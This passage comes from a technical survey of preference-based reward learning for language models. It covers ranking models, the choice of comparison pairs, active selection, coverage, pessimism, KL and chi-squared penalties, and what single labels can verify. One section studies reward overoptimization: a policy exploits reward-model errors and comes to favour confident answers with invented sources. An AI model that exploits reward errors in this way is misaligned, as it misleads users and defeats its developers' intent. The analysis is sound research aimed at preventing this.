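This loss still treats the pairs as if they were independent. The Plackett-Luce model describes the whole ranking instead. It supposes that the annotator picks the best response, removes it, picks the best of the rest, and continues until none remain. With rewards a, b and c for three responses,

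P(A, then B, then C) = e^a/(e^a + e^b + e^c) × e^b/(e^b + e^c).

With two responses, the Plackett-Luce model of rankings is the Bradley-Terry model. In 2023, Zhu and colleagues proved that fitting full rankings by maximum likelihood and splitting them into pairs both recover the true reward in the limit when it is linear. Fitting full rankings is asymptotically more efficient, meaning that its estimates vary less when there are enough rankings. Simulations with three features and up to 500 rankings showed the same advantage, which was larger for rankings of nine responses than for rankings of four.

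Zhu and colleagues' error bounds for finite samples favour splitting each ranking into pairs, because the bound for the full ranking includes an extra factor of K² for K responses. They think this factor comes from a loose proof. In practice, people may not rank nine long texts as the model describes, and they cite advice against asking anyone to rank more than seven options. If annotators order the top responses carefully and the rest hastily, the full likelihood is no longer guaranteed to do better than splitting.

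### Comparing responses to different prompts

Sun and colleagues favour comparing responses to different prompts because wider reward gaps are easier to judge. They calculate the benefit using an example in which the rewards of responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with variance v. An annotator picks the better of two responses with probability σ(bΔ), where Δ is the difference in reward and b measures the annotator's ability. About 67.5% of labels are correct when b²v = 1, 72.5% when b²v = 2 and 84.3% when b²v = 10.

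Comparing responses to different prompts has the same effect as increasing v. If average rewards also vary between prompts with variance v, the variance of the reward difference doubles, and accuracy rises from 67.5% to 72.5% with the same annotators. Sun and colleagues' theorem is more general. It assumes that rewards have the same symmetric, single-peaked distribution for every prompt, apart from its centre and width, and that annotators' accuracy rises with the reward difference at a decreasing rate. Under these assumptions, annotators label pairs from different prompts at least as accurately, on average, as pairs from the same prompt.

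A more accurate label is not necessarily more useful. Part of the larger reward difference between responses to different prompts comes from the prompts' average rewards, which don't matter when choosing among responses to one prompt. The experiments account for this by testing each reward model on choosing among responses to the same prompt. Reward models trained on pairs from different prompts picked responses with higher gold reward than those trained on same-prompt pairs, on both helpfulness and harmlessness data.

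Further tests found that pairing responses across prompts helped more when the responses to each prompt were similar in reward. The team ranked ten responses to each prompt by gold reward. When it compared the two middle responses, same-prompt training often produced a reward model that failed to improve on the base model, and pairing across prompts helped substantially. Pairing across prompts made little difference when the team compared the best response with the worst. Two randomly chosen responses were about as close in reward as the two middle ones, so the method may also help substantially with ordinary preference data.

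The main objection to comparing responses across prompts is that people may have no common scale for them. People may struggle to say whether a good recipe is better than a mediocre explanation of tax law. Annotators might judge which question was harder or which topic they care about more, instead of response quality. Fondness for a topic cancels out only when both responses answer the same prompt. Sun and colleagues used gold reward models as annotators, which score every response on a single scale, so their experiments could not reveal this problem. A study with human annotators would have to show that the benefit of larger reward differences outweighs the extra disagreement.

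DPO has an additional difficulty comparing responses to different prompts, because the reward implied by a policy's probabilities leaves out a term that depends only on the prompt (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026, *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*). DPO would need to estimate this term, which means summing over all possible responses.

### Generating many responses and labelling one pair

A developer can also keep one pair per prompt but choose the pair from a larger set of responses. In best-of-N sampling, a model generates N responses to a prompt, a judge identifies the best, and the developer pairs it with a randomly chosen one of the others. When N = 2, this is the usual method.

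Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show that a larger N has two opposing effects. They analyse a simplified version in which the losing response is a fresh, independent sample. Let F(y) be the share of generated responses with a reward no higher than that of y. The reward difference that a Bradley-Terry fit learns for two responses y and y′ is then

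N × log(F(y)/F(y′)) + a term that stays bounded as N grows.

For responses at the 90th and 50th percentiles, the first term rises from 1.2 at N = 2 to 9.4 at N = 16. The wider margin makes an estimation error less likely to reverse their order. But at larger N the winners come almost entirely from the top of the range, so the data rarely include comparisons between two middling responses. Connectivity, which measures how well the training pairs constrain the test pairs, can fall exponentially with N.

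The best N therefore depends on the number of labelled pairs. In simulations, a large N was more accurate with few pairs, but with 131,072 pairs, N = 2 was more accurate than N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points. The team also trained reward models on responses to UltraFeedback prompts, with another reward model as the judge. In these experiments, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. With more data, a small N became as accurate as the larger one, but never more accurate.

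This apparent fourfold saving in labels comes from counting pairs rather than judgments. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that a knockout tournament can find the best of N responses with about log₂ N comparisons, which is 4 for N = 16, but that is the number of rounds. A tournament among 16 responses takes 15 comparisons, so finding 2,048 winners would take 30,720, nearly four times as many as the 8,192 pairs at N = 2. The saving is real if another model judges the responses or if people can pick a winner at a glance, which is more plausible for images than for long texts.

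The range of responses matters as well as N. In a test on safety data, sampling more low-scoring responses improved accuracy, while sampling more high-scoring ones reduced it. The proposed explanation is that the margin between two responses grows when more of the generated responses fall between them. For safety, the important boundary is between harmful and acceptable responses, so mediocre responses are useful.

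### Active selection of prompts and pairs

Active selection uses a model to choose which pairs to label from an existing pool, whereas Pukdee and colleagues change how the pairs are generated. Active selection is most promising when a few prompts contain nearly all the information about some feature. Mukherjee and colleagues give an example with L prompts, only one of which is informative about a particular feature. Ignoring logarithms, the bound on the largest squared error is of order dL/n under uniform sampling and d²/n under their optimal plan. With L = 10,000 prompts and d = 3 features, the first bound is over 3,000 times larger.

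An informative pair should have an unusual feature difference and an uncertain result. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, combine both requirements in a classical method called D-optimal design. It chooses the batch of pairs that maximizes the determinant of

Σᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ),

where p̂ᵢ is the current model's estimate of the probability that the first response wins. The factor p̂(1 − p̂) is small for lopsided pairs, whose labels reveal little. For a neural reward model, z comes from the features just before the final layer. The team compared eight selection rules on two datasets, using language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Classical design methods applied to these features gave the best and most stable results, and allowing pairs from different prompts made labelling more efficient.

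Han and colleagues choose which pairs to label by their effect on the final policy. Errors in some directions of the parameter space barely change the policy's behaviour, so labels that measure those directions are of little use. Their criterion weights the uncertainty in each direction by its effect on the policy. They prove upper and lower bounds for DPO that depend on this same criterion, up to constants. Computing the criterion exactly requires the best policy, which is unknown, so in practice they use the reference policy instead. This lets them choose the whole batch before collecting any labels.

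They tested the method on movie reviews with GPT-2-large, selecting 175 of 1,000 prompts in one experiment and one pair from eight responses per prompt in another. In both, training on the selected pairs gave more reward at the same KL divergence than training on an arbitrary choice. They also trained Pythia-2.8B on 80,400 (50%) or 96,480 (60%) of the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF. GPT-4.1 preferred the responses of the model trained on selected pairs more often at every sampling temperature tested. Because these budgets cover at least half the pool, the HH-RLHF experiment provides little evidence about choosing a small number of labels.

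In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that a rule for selecting prompts and response pairs did not significantly improve win rate over random selection, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, which collects labels on fresh responses from the current policy. The rule first picked prompts where the policy's responses varied most, then pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward.

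The rule did help in runs prone to collapse. With one judge, randomly selected pairs lowered Gemma-2B's average score on seven standard benchmarks by 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9 across runs, while active selection left it almost unchanged. The gaps were far smaller for the stronger models.

Oh and colleagues suggest that modern models already produce informative responses, which leaves little for selection to improve. Han and colleagues used older models, which may explain part of the difference in results. The selection rule probably also contributes, because it favours pairs with the largest predicted reward difference. The model already expects the result of those comparisons, so D-optimal design would give them little weight. The experiment by Oh and colleagues is therefore good evidence against one popular rule but weak evidence against active selection in general.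 The extra computing time also matters less when people provide the labels, because their wages may far exceed the cost of computation.

Active selection can also worsen predictions when the reward model omits something that affects preferences. For example, if the model fits a single length effect for all prompts, selecting extra prompts that call for short answers lowers that effect and makes predictions on ordinary prompts less accurate.

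## How coverage and pessimism turn reward error into a policy guarantee

The fitted reward will be wrong about some responses however a developer spends the labelling budget, and training moves the policy towards the responses that the reward overrates. A small average error on the labelled pairs does little to prevent this, because the trained policy produces responses in different proportions from the data.

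Suppose 99% of the reference policy's responses to a prompt are ordinary, with a true reward of 0. The other 1%, such as confident answers with invented sources, have a true reward of −1. The reward model scores the ordinary responses correctly but gives the rare ones +2, an error of 3. If both responses in a pair come from the reference policy, only about 2% of pairs contain one ordinary and one rare response, so the error lowers held-out accuracy by less than one percentage point. A policy that maximizes the reward model's score would still give a rare response every time.

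A KL penalty prevents this only if it is strong. With penalty weight τ and fitted reward r̂, the best policy is

π(y | x) ∝ πref(y | x) exp(r̂(x, y)/τ).

In the example, this policy gives a rare response 7% of the time at τ = 1 and 97% of the time at τ = 0.25.

### Two measures of coverage

For a linear reward, a policy's value depends only on the average features of its responses. Write φ̄(π) for that average when prompts arrive as usual and π answers them. Since comparisons only reveal differences, the value needs a baseline, which can be any fixed feature vector v. One natural choice is the reference policy's average. The error in the estimated gain of π over the baseline satisfies

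|(θ̂ − θ*)·(φ̄(π) − v)| ≤ ‖θ̂ − θ*‖ × Λ(π), where Λ(π)² = (φ̄(π) − v)ᵀΣ⁻¹(φ̄(π) − v).

The first factor is the root-mean-square error on the compared pairs, which the linear lemma bounds. The coverage coefficient Λ(π) is large when the policy shifts the features in a direction along which the compared responses rarely differ. In the brevity example, a policy might shorten answers by one unit only when users ask for brevity. Its Λ is 0.1 if 1% of its prompts include that request, as in the data, and 5 if half do.

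Zhu and colleagues show why the baseline v matters with an example of two actions, whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature is the same for both, so comparisons give no information about its weight. The coefficient is infinite for both actions when v = 0, but at most 1 when v = (1, 0), because subtracting v cancels the first feature.

Another measure compares probabilities. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* uses

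C(π) = E[π(y | x)/πref(y | x)],

where the average is over responses from π. The reference policy itself has C = 1. A policy that always gives a response with reference probability p has C = 1/p. Picking the best of N reference samples gives C = N²/(2N − 1) if there are no ties, which is about 8.3 for N = 16.

To see how C enters a guarantee, let e(x, y) be the error in the fitted reward, apart from each prompt's arbitrary constant, and let M be its mean square over reference responses. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

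average of e under π ≤ √(C(π) × M).

In the opening example, M is 0.01 × 3² = 0.09. The policy at τ = 0.25 has C = 94, so the bound is 2.9, and the reward model overestimates that policy by the same amount.

Both coefficients average over prompts, so neither requires a prompt to appear twice. The feature-based one is usually more useful for long texts, because a response that the reference policy would almost never generate word for word can still have ordinary features. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) defines a related coefficient from feature covariances. This coefficient never exceeds the largest probability ratio and can be much smaller.

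A guarantee under single-policy coverage depends only on how well the data cover the comparator, which is the policy the trained policy has to match. All-policy coverage is much more demanding because the data must cover every policy that training could produce.

### Counting labels for each prompt

Many classical guarantees count observations separately for every prompt and response. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach for a problem with S prompts and A possible responses to each, where the learner observes noisy rewards instead of comparisons. The algorithm averages the observed rewards for each response, subtracts a penalty that shrinks with the number of observations, and applies the exponential formula above.

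Let C* be the largest ratio between the best KL-regularized policy and the reference policy. Ignoring logarithms, the loss is of order SAC*/(τn) when the KL penalty is strong and √(SAC*/n) when it is weak. Matching lower bounds show that no method can improve on these rates in the worst case.

When every prompt appears once, S grows as fast as n, so neither bound shrinks. The second bound stays at √(AC*), which is more than 1, even though rewards in this problem lie between 0 and 1. Ji and colleagues also show that with fewer than about SAC* log A observations, every method has a worst-case loss of at least order 1/log A. Single-comparison data always fall below that number, however many prompts they contain. With 100,000 prompts, two responses each and 95% confidence, the algorithm's penalty on a response seen once is about eight times the reward range.

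The difficulty comes from letting each prompt have its own unrelated rewards, which a linear reward on shared features avoids.

### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

Zhu and colleagues combine the linear fit with pessimism, which means judging each policy by the lowest value that the data leave plausible. Their method has four steps:

1. Fit the weights θ̂ by maximum likelihood.
2. Form a confidence set of all weights θ with ‖θ − θ̂‖ ≤ f, where f is the error bound from the linear lemma, of order √(d/n)/γ. With probability at least 1 − δ, this set contains the true weights.
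3. For each policy, find the lowest value over the baseline that any weights in the set give it. This worst case is θ̂·(φ̄(π) − v) − f × Λ(π).
4. Choose the policy with the highest worst case.

The guarantee follows quickly. If the set contains the true weights, the true value of the chosen policy π̂ is at least its worst case. That is at least the worst case of any comparator π, which lies at most 2fΛ(π) below π's true value. Therefore

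J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2f × Λ(π).

Only the comparator's coverage appears in this bound. Without pessimism, the proof would also need to bound Λ(π̂), and a score-maximizing policy can end up where coverage is worst. The bound holds for every comparator at once, so π̂ still competes with every policy that the data cover well, even if they cover the best policy poorly.

For a fixed reward range, the loss is of order Λ√(d/n). Zhu and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order when d > 6, Λ ≥ 2 and n is at least a constant times dΛ². Their hard problems have d/3 prompts that share no features, each with three responses. On each prompt, only a fraction 2/Λ² of the comparisons measure one of the two differences that matter. Because comparisons on one prompt don't help with another, d is in effect a count of prompts, as S is for Ji and colleagues.

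The linear lemma's loose constants make this confidence set hard to use as it stands. With 4,096 features, 100,000 comparisons and rewards between −1 and 1, √(d/n)/γ is about 1.9, so a developer would rarely find a policy whose worst case beat the baseline.

### Four actions and one rare comparison

Zhu and colleagues also give a problem in which the plain maximum likelihood estimate fails at every sample size. It has one prompt, four actions and true weights (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

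| Action | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | n − 1, all with a₂ |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | n |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1, with a₂ |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | none |

The reward difference between a₁ and a₂ is the second weight, which the data measure n − 1 times. The difference between a₂ and a₃ is the first weight, which the data measure only once. Although a₂ is worse than a₃ by 1, it wins that one comparison 27% of the time. When it does, the estimate of the first weight is positive, so a₁ looks better than a₄ and a₂ looks better than a₃. The highest estimated reward then belongs to a₁ or a₂, and a policy that picks either loses at least 1.

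According to the theorem, the expected loss is at least 0.1 for every n > 1, although the proof assumes n > 500. The 0.1 bound is conservative, since a 27% chance of losing 1 gives an expected loss of about 0.27.

The example resembles the three-armed bandit with one rarely compared arm, but here the actions share features. Coverage therefore depends on how often the data measure a difference rather than how often an action appears. The best action, a₄, never appears in the data, yet its advantage over a₃ is exactly the weight that the data measure well. The values of a₁ and a₂ relative to a₃ are uncertain, even though a₁ and a₂ are compared frequently.

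Pessimism handles this case correctly when the baseline v is set to the features of a₃, which are 0. Λ is then close to 1 for a₄ but at least √n for a₁ and a₂. Since f shrinks as 1/√n, the penalty on a₄ goes to zero, while the penalties on a₁ and a₂ stay large enough to rule them out. The pessimistic policy may choose a₃ at first, losing 0.1, but switches to a₄ once there is enough data to establish its small advantage. The switch takes about 1,500 comparisons with an ordinary 95% margin instead of the theoretical one.

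As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the baseline, which in this example belongs to a₂. Relative to a₂, the uncertain actions are a₃ and a₄, so a pessimistic policy picks a₁ or a₂, for a loss of about 1. The theorem still holds, but Λ for the best action is now about √n, so the bound never shrinks. Pessimism makes a policy fall back on its baseline when the data are unclear, so the baseline itself has to be acceptable. For a language model, the reference policy's average features are a safer baseline than the most common feature vector in the data.

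In simulations of the example, the plain estimate's error on compared pairs shrank as the number of comparisons grew from 10 to 500, but the policy based on it did not improve. The pessimistic policy's loss fell towards zero.

### Why a KL penalty may be too weak

Zhu and colleagues see their result as justifying the KL penalty in InstructGPT, which keeps the policy near responses that the data cover. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* argues that this penalty is too weak to act as pessimism and replaces it with the chi-squared divergence. This divergence equals C(π) − 1, apart from a constant factor in some definitions.

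The argument for it starts from the Cauchy-Schwarz bound. Write Ĵ(π) for the value of π under the fitted reward. For any β > 0,

Ĵ(π) − J(π) ≤ √(C(π) × M) ≤ βC(π) + M/(4β).

So Ĵ(π) − βC(π) is a lower bound on the true value, apart from a constant that is the same for all policies. Maximizing it is a form of pessimism that doesn't require constructing a confidence set. With the best choice of β, the loss against a comparator π is at most 2√(C(π) × M). If M falls as 1/n, reaching a loss of ε takes on the order of C(π)/ε² comparisons. The best β depends on C(π) and M, which a developer can only estimate.

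KL divergence cannot play this role because it grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio. Always giving a response whose reference probability is one in a million has a KL divergence of only 13.8, while C is a million. The opening example shows the same difference on a smaller scale:

| Penalty and weight | Probability of a rare response | KL divergence | C(π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, 1 | 7% | 0.08 | 1.4 |
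| KL, 0.5 | 36% | 0.99 | 13 |
| KL, 0.25 | 97% | 4.3 | 94 |
| Chi-squared, 0.25 | 5% | 0.04 | 1.2 |

KL and chi-squared penalties with the same weight are not generally equally strict. More importantly, the policy responds differently to high scores under each. When a rare response scores Δ higher than the others, a KL penalty with weight τ can multiply its probability by nearly exp(Δ/τ), while a chi-squared penalty with weight β multiplies it by at most 1 + Δ/(2β).

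The resulting algorithm, χPO, is a one-line change to DPO. It replaces the logarithm of π/πref with the logarithm plus the ratio itself, which corresponds to a mixture of KL and chi-squared penalties. Its guarantee assumes the Bradley-Terry model but requires only single-policy coverage and, unlike the linear result, applies to general policy classes. The same paper proves that when preferences need not follow any reward, no algorithm can learn the equilibrium policy under single-policy coverage alone.

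### When the plain estimate is enough

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. Greedy sampling means fitting the reward by maximum likelihood and putting it into the exponential formula with no allowance for uncertainty. They prove that this comes within ε of the best policy with on the order of 1/ε comparisons, whereas pessimism needs on the order of 1/ε² in the linear case.

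Part of the explanation is that they measure loss differently, using true reward minus the KL penalty. This objective is curved around its maximum, so a small error in the policy lowers it only in proportion to the square of that error. The loss is at most 1/τ times the reward's mean squared error, measured under a policy close to the trained one. Mean squared error falls as 1/n, so the number of samples needed to reach loss ε grows as 1/ε.

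To control that error with data from the reference policy, they use the fact that the exponential formula limits how far the policy can move. With rewards between 0 and 1, no response becomes more than exp(1/τ) times as likely as before. Every policy the method can produce is therefore covered, but the coefficient may be enormous. For N candidate reward functions, their theorem requires

n ≥ (6/τ) × exp(2/τ + 1) × C₀ × log(N/δ)/ε.

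C₀ measures how well the data cover pairs of reference responses. The paper defines it from the observed frequencies of responses to each prompt, which would make it infinite when a prompt has only one pair. The bound makes sense for single-comparison data if C₀ instead uses the distribution from which the responses were drawn. It then equals 1 when both responses come from the reference policy.

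The factor in front of C₀ is about 120 at τ = 1, 1.8 million at τ = 0.2 and 80 billion at τ = 0.1. This exponential growth as τ shrinks reconciles the two papers. Suppose a developer wants to match the true reward of a comparator that gives only a tenth of the reference policy's responses, each ten times as often. Its C is 10 and its KL divergence is log 10, or about 2.3. The KL penalty can lower true reward by up to 2.3τ, so keeping that loss below 0.1 requires τ of about 0.043. The factor exp(2/τ) is then about 10²⁰. At ε = 0.1, a method whose sample size grows as C/ε² would need about 1,000 comparisons, times a factor for the complexity of the reward.

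Greedy sampling is thus efficient when the policy is meant to stay close to the reference, but its guarantee becomes useless when the penalty is weak enough to allow large gains. Pessimistic methods for the same KL-regularized objective also reach the 1/ε rate, but their bounds replace the factor exp(1/τ) with the coverage of the best policy, which is never worse and may be far better.

*Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) gives a case where greedy sampling fails when the penalty is weak, which an upper bound alone does not show. In a single decision, the reference policy gives half its probability to one main action and divides the other half among many rare actions. The main action leads to a good outcome 75% of the time and each rare action 50% of the time. There are enough rare actions that each appears in the data about once on average.

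By chance, a constant fraction of the rare actions appear exactly once, with a good outcome, so the plain estimate of their success probability is 1. If τ is small, the exponential formula then puts at least half its probability on these actions. The expected loss is at least 9% of the value of a good outcome, even though the data cover the best policy well at every sample size. Liu's condition caps τ at 1/35 of that value, and the cap shrinks as the dataset grows. A pessimistic estimator's loss on the same problems tends to zero.

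Something similar would happen with single-comparison data if every response had its own free score, although Liu's data record outcomes instead of preferences. Liu leaves open whether pessimism is needed when the penalty is strong.

Wu and colleagues simulated online learning, in which the algorithm collects labels as it goes, with six actions and τ = 1. Greedy sampling did almost as well as methods that deliberately explore uncertain actions, but exp(2/τ) is only 7.4 at τ = 1, so the simulations do not test the difficult range. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, find the same trade-off in their bounds for online learning. Greedy sampling has the better bound under a strong penalty, and deliberate exploration has the better one as the penalty weakens.

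### What no offline method can avoid

With pessimism, the guarantee no longer depends on how well the data cover policies the learner might wrongly choose, but it must still depend on how well they cover the target policy, which the learner is trying to find. Kim and colleagues prove that this second dependence is unavoidable when all responses in the preference data come from the reference policy. Their hard case has one prompt and d responses. The target policy is nearly uniform, but the reference policy gives one response almost all the probability. Most sampled pairs therefore contain that response twice, so their labels give no information about the rewards.

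Writing K for their coverage coefficient, they show that every estimator has, in the worst case,

average KL(π* ‖ π̂) ≥ constant × min(K/n, 1/d²).

Any offline method may need at least on the order of K/ε comparisons to reach a small KL error ε. The error in the policy's parameters shrinks only as √(K/n). K grows exponentially with the distance between the target policy's parameters and the reference policy's.

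Collecting new labels during training reduces the error faster. In Kim and colleagues' analysis of online DPO, a first batch of roughly K comparisons moves the policy close enough to the target that the next batch covers it better, and the error then shrinks by a constant factor each round. Ignoring other constants, reaching a parameter error of 0.01 takes about 4.6 × K comparisons online and 10,000 × K offline. The result assumes a linear model and labels that follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, but it supports Meta's practice of gathering comparisons from the newest model before each round. None of those comparisons has to repeat a prompt.

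### Pessimism for a neural reward

For a neural reward model, the natural confidence set contains every network that fits the comparisons almost as well as the best one. A policy's pessimistic value is the lowest value that any of these networks assigns it. Nobody can search that set exactly. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* calls the difficulty of quantifying reward uncertainty perhaps the greatest barrier to pessimism in language models.

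Zhu and colleagues extend their lemma to rewards that depend smoothly but not linearly on their parameters. The error bound then gains a term that depends on the reward's curvature and does not shrink as n grows. A confidence set built from this bound would stay wide even with unlimited data. They leave a better bound as an open problem.

Developers can approximate pessimism in several ways:

- They can treat the features before the last layer as fixed and subtract the linear penalty. This ignores any error in the features themselves.
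- They can train several reward models and use the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the spread. The models may agree on a wrong score, especially if they share a base model and training data.
- They can penalize the policy instead of the reward, as the KL and chi-squared penalties do. This avoids estimating uncertainty but treats all equally improbable responses alike, even when shared features make some of their rewards easy to predict.
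- They can add a term to DPO that rewards the policy for keeping probability on the reference policy's responses. The known guarantees for this method require a convex set of policies, which language models do not form, and *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* shows that the guarantee can fail without convexity.

Conformal uncertainty sets replace the theoretical confidence set with one calibrated on held-out comparisons, and they offer a different kind of guarantee.

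The experimental evidence for these approximations is thin. The χPO experiments compare it with DPO on only one summarization task, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about open-ended chat. Liu simulated two pessimistic estimators on a problem where the data cover the best policy's path well, and both lost more than the plain estimate. At the simulated sample sizes, the theoretical bounds were larger than the loss from keeping the reference policy. Pessimism hurts performance when coverage is good, and current theory gives little help in deciding how strong the penalty should be.

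Pessimism also protects only against errors that the confidence set allows for. If the reward model lacks a feature for requests for brevity, every reward in the set makes the same mistake on those prompts, so optimizing the worst case gives no more protection against it than optimizing the estimate. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* analyses such a mismatch for linear rewards. RLHF's bound includes an extra loss proportional to the mismatch, which more data cannot reduce. DPO can make the corresponding term small by adjusting τ, but this result assumes that DPO's policy class contains the best regularized policy, so the policy class must be correctly specified instead of the reward model.

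## What can be verified without repeated labels

A pessimistic policy guards against every reward in some plausible set, so a developer needs to know whether single labels can show that the set is right. Suppose that the two responses to every prompt differ in length, and imagine two ways in which people might judge them:

- In the noisy world, the longer response wins with probability 0.7 on every prompt.
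- In the split world, the longer response always wins on 70% of prompts and always loses on the other 30%, and nothing in the embedding indicates which prompts are which.

Suppose that in a noisy world every label favours the longer response with probability 0.7, while in a split world 70% of prompts always favour the longer response and the rest always favour the shorter one. With one label per prompt, both worlds produce independent labels that each favour the longer response with probability 0.7, so no method can tell the worlds apart, however many prompts the dataset has. In both, a reward model fits a gap of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, and predicts 70% of new labels correctly. That gap is right for every prompt in the noisy world, where no model can beat 70%, but wrong for every prompt in the split world, where a better embedding could raise accuracy to 100%.

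A second independent label on each prompt distinguishes the noisy world from the split world. Two labels on the same prompt agree 58% of the time in the noisy world (0.7² + 0.3²) and always agree in the split world. Ten prompts with two labels each are usually enough, because all ten pairs would agree only 0.4% of the time in the noisy world.

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example with the same structure. A model assigns a 50% chance that a patient's bone needs a cast, either because the X-ray is ambiguous or because the model cannot tell clear positives from clear negatives. Distinguishing the two cases requires two doctors' opinions on each X-ray.

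Single labels could still rule out the noisy world if a model with better features reached 80% accuracy on new labels. Failing to find such a model would not rule out the split world.

### Why a valid interval must cover the label

Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proves a general version of this limit. Let p be the probability that the first response wins on a given input. A 90% interval is a rule that uses n labelled inputs to produce a range for p at a new input. The range must contain p at least 90% of the time, on average over new inputs, for every possible distribution of inputs and labels. If inputs never repeat, any such interval must also contain the new input's label, 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time.

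The proof builds a split world out of any other world:

1. Draw a list of M inputs from the original world, with M much larger than n². Give each input a permanent label, drawn with that input's own win probability.
2. Define a second world that picks inputs at random from this list and always gives them their permanent labels. The true win probability of each input is now 0 or 1, the same as its label.
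3. The interval has to be valid in the second world too, so there it contains the label at least 90% of the time.
4. A sample of n + 1 inputs from the list includes a repeat with probability at most about n²/M. Without a repeat, the sample looks exactly like one from the original world, so the interval must contain the label almost as often there. Since M can be as large as we like, the difference vanishes.

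An interval for p that usually has to include 0 or 1 cannot shrink around a value such as 0.7. If p is 0.7 on every input, the average length of a 90% interval is at least 1 − 0.1/(2 × 0.3) = 0.83, out of a possible 1, however much data is collected. Short intervals are possible only when labels are nearly certain. At p = 0.99, for example, the minimum average length is 0.05.

The theorem limits guarantees about estimates, not the estimates themselves. Logistic regression would estimate p very precisely in the noisy world, but the data would not be enough to verify that the estimate applies to individual prompts.

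### How many repeats are enough

Text comes in discrete units, so inputs can repeat in principle. Lee and Barber (2021) measure how often they repeat in *Distribution-free inference for regression* using the effective support size M, roughly the number of distinct inputs that account for most of the probability. They show that a valid interval built from n samples has average length at least of order M^(1/4)/√n, up to a constant ceiling. Intervals can therefore shrink towards zero only if M is well below n².

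An input here is the prompt together with both responses, since the annotator judges them together. A prompt can appear a thousand times without repeating an input if the model generates new responses each time. A million prompts with a million possible response pairs each would give M = 10¹² possible inputs. If all of them were equally likely, the expected number of pairs of identical inputs among n = 100,000 comparisons would be about n²/(2M) = 10¹⁰/(2 × 10¹²) = 0.005.

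The threshold is n² instead of n because a few repeats are enough to check a model. Lee and Barber start from a model that predicts a win probability q for each input, and test it on inputs that occur at least twice in separate data. When an input has two labels a and b, their calculation reduces to the product (a − q)(b − q), which equals (p − q)² on average. With a single label, the closest substitute is (a − q)², which on average equals

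p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The first term is label noise and the second is the model's error. One label reveals only their sum. In the two worlds, a model that predicts q = 0.7 everywhere gives these averages:

| Quantity | Noisy world | Split world |
|---|---|---|
| Share of labels favouring the longer response | 70% | 70% |
| Average of (a − q)² | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Share of prompts on which two labels agree | 58% | 100% |
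| Average of (a − q)(b − q) | 0 | 0.21 |

The inputs that repeat are a random sample, so the error on them is also evidence about the error on inputs that never appear in the data. A developer can create repeats by having annotators relabel randomly chosen pairs. With 1,000 relabelled pairs in the noisy world, the standard error of the estimated squared error is about 0.007, which is small enough to show that the root-mean-square error in p is below roughly 0.1. Because this is an average, up to 10% of pairs could still have errors of about 0.3.

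Lee and Barber's lower bound stays the same even if the developer knows the exact distribution of inputs, so unlimited unlabelled prompts would not lower it. But its constants are loose. When inputs never repeat and p is 0.7, it implies only that an interval with 90% coverage must have a length of at least about 0.06, compared with Barber's 0.83.

### What assumed smoothness buys

If similar inputs have similar win probabilities, labels on neighbouring prompts can serve as approximate repeats. If the smoothness β is known and the embedding has d coordinates, confidence intervals for the win probabilities can shrink in proportion to n^(−β/(2β+d)), where n is the number of labels. For β = 1 and n = 100,000, this factor is 0.15 when d = 4 and 0.53 when d = 16.

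The same data cannot confirm the smoothness assumption. In the split world, two neighbouring prompts can have opposite preferences, each of them certain. Across pairs of neighbouring prompts, labels agree 58% of the time, as in the noisy world, so an analyst who assumes smoothness will infer the noisy world in both cases. The data can reveal some violations, such as a sharp change along a boundary that a model can find, but not irregular variation among prompts with one label each.

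Data are also of limited use in choosing how much smoothness to assume. Barber cites earlier results showing that an analyst who assumes a low smoothness β₀ to be safe cannot get a shorter interval at a given input when the true function is smoother. If the interval only has to be right for most inputs, the analyst can benefit from extra smoothness up to 2β₀.

The linear error bound makes an even stronger assumption, that all comparisons with the same feature difference have the same win probability. In the length example, its interval would narrow around 0.85 as comparisons are added. That value is correct in the noisy world but wrong for every prompt in the split world.

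### What held-out single labels can test

Some properties need no assumption beyond random sampling, because they are averages of something that one label per input reveals:

- Average accuracy. With 10,000 held-out labels, the standard error is about half a percentage point.
- Which of two models predicts probabilities better. The noise term p(1 − p) is the same for both models, so it cancels when we subtract one average of (a − q)² from the other. Single labels can therefore rank models by their error without measuring how large either error is.
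- Calibration over groups. With 500 labels on prompts where the model predicts 70%, the observed share of wins has a standard error of two percentage points.

Checking calibration within groups can reveal errors that overall accuracy hides. For example, a hundred labels on brevity prompts would expose a model that lacks a feature for them, since its prediction would be off by 46 points and the standard error is only about 4. But the developer has to think to check that group. The check also can't distinguish the noisy world from the split world, because a prediction of 0.7 is calibrated in both and no group the developer can define from the embedding would show a difference.

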